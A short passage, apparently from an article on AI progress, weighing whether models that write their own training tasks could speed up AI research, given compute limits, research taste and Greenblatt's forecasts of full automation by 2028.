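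Computing capacity is another limit. If a task costs $1,000 to buy and $2,400 to train on, free tasks would let a lab train on only about 40% more of them for the same money. A frontier lab that was short of sound tasks rather than money would gain more, but only until it ran out of chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, far slower than the tenfold increase in RL compute every four months between o1 and o3.

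Faster progress would therefore require models to do more than write environments. They might learn more from each rollout, so that a lab needs fewer chips, or acquire enough taste to choose good experiments and judge work that software can't grade. Greenblatt thinks models that match top researchers at using expensive computing are at least several years away at the current rate of progress. He adds that much AI research is fairly routine, so fast models with only moderate taste could speed it up a lot while people supply the ideas. In 2026 he raised his estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%.

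Fable 5.2's score could be an early sign of such a loop, but a large pretraining run could produce the same jump. If the loop is responsible, the next few record scores should be even further from the old trend, and the largest gains should come in fields where models can check the tasks they write.
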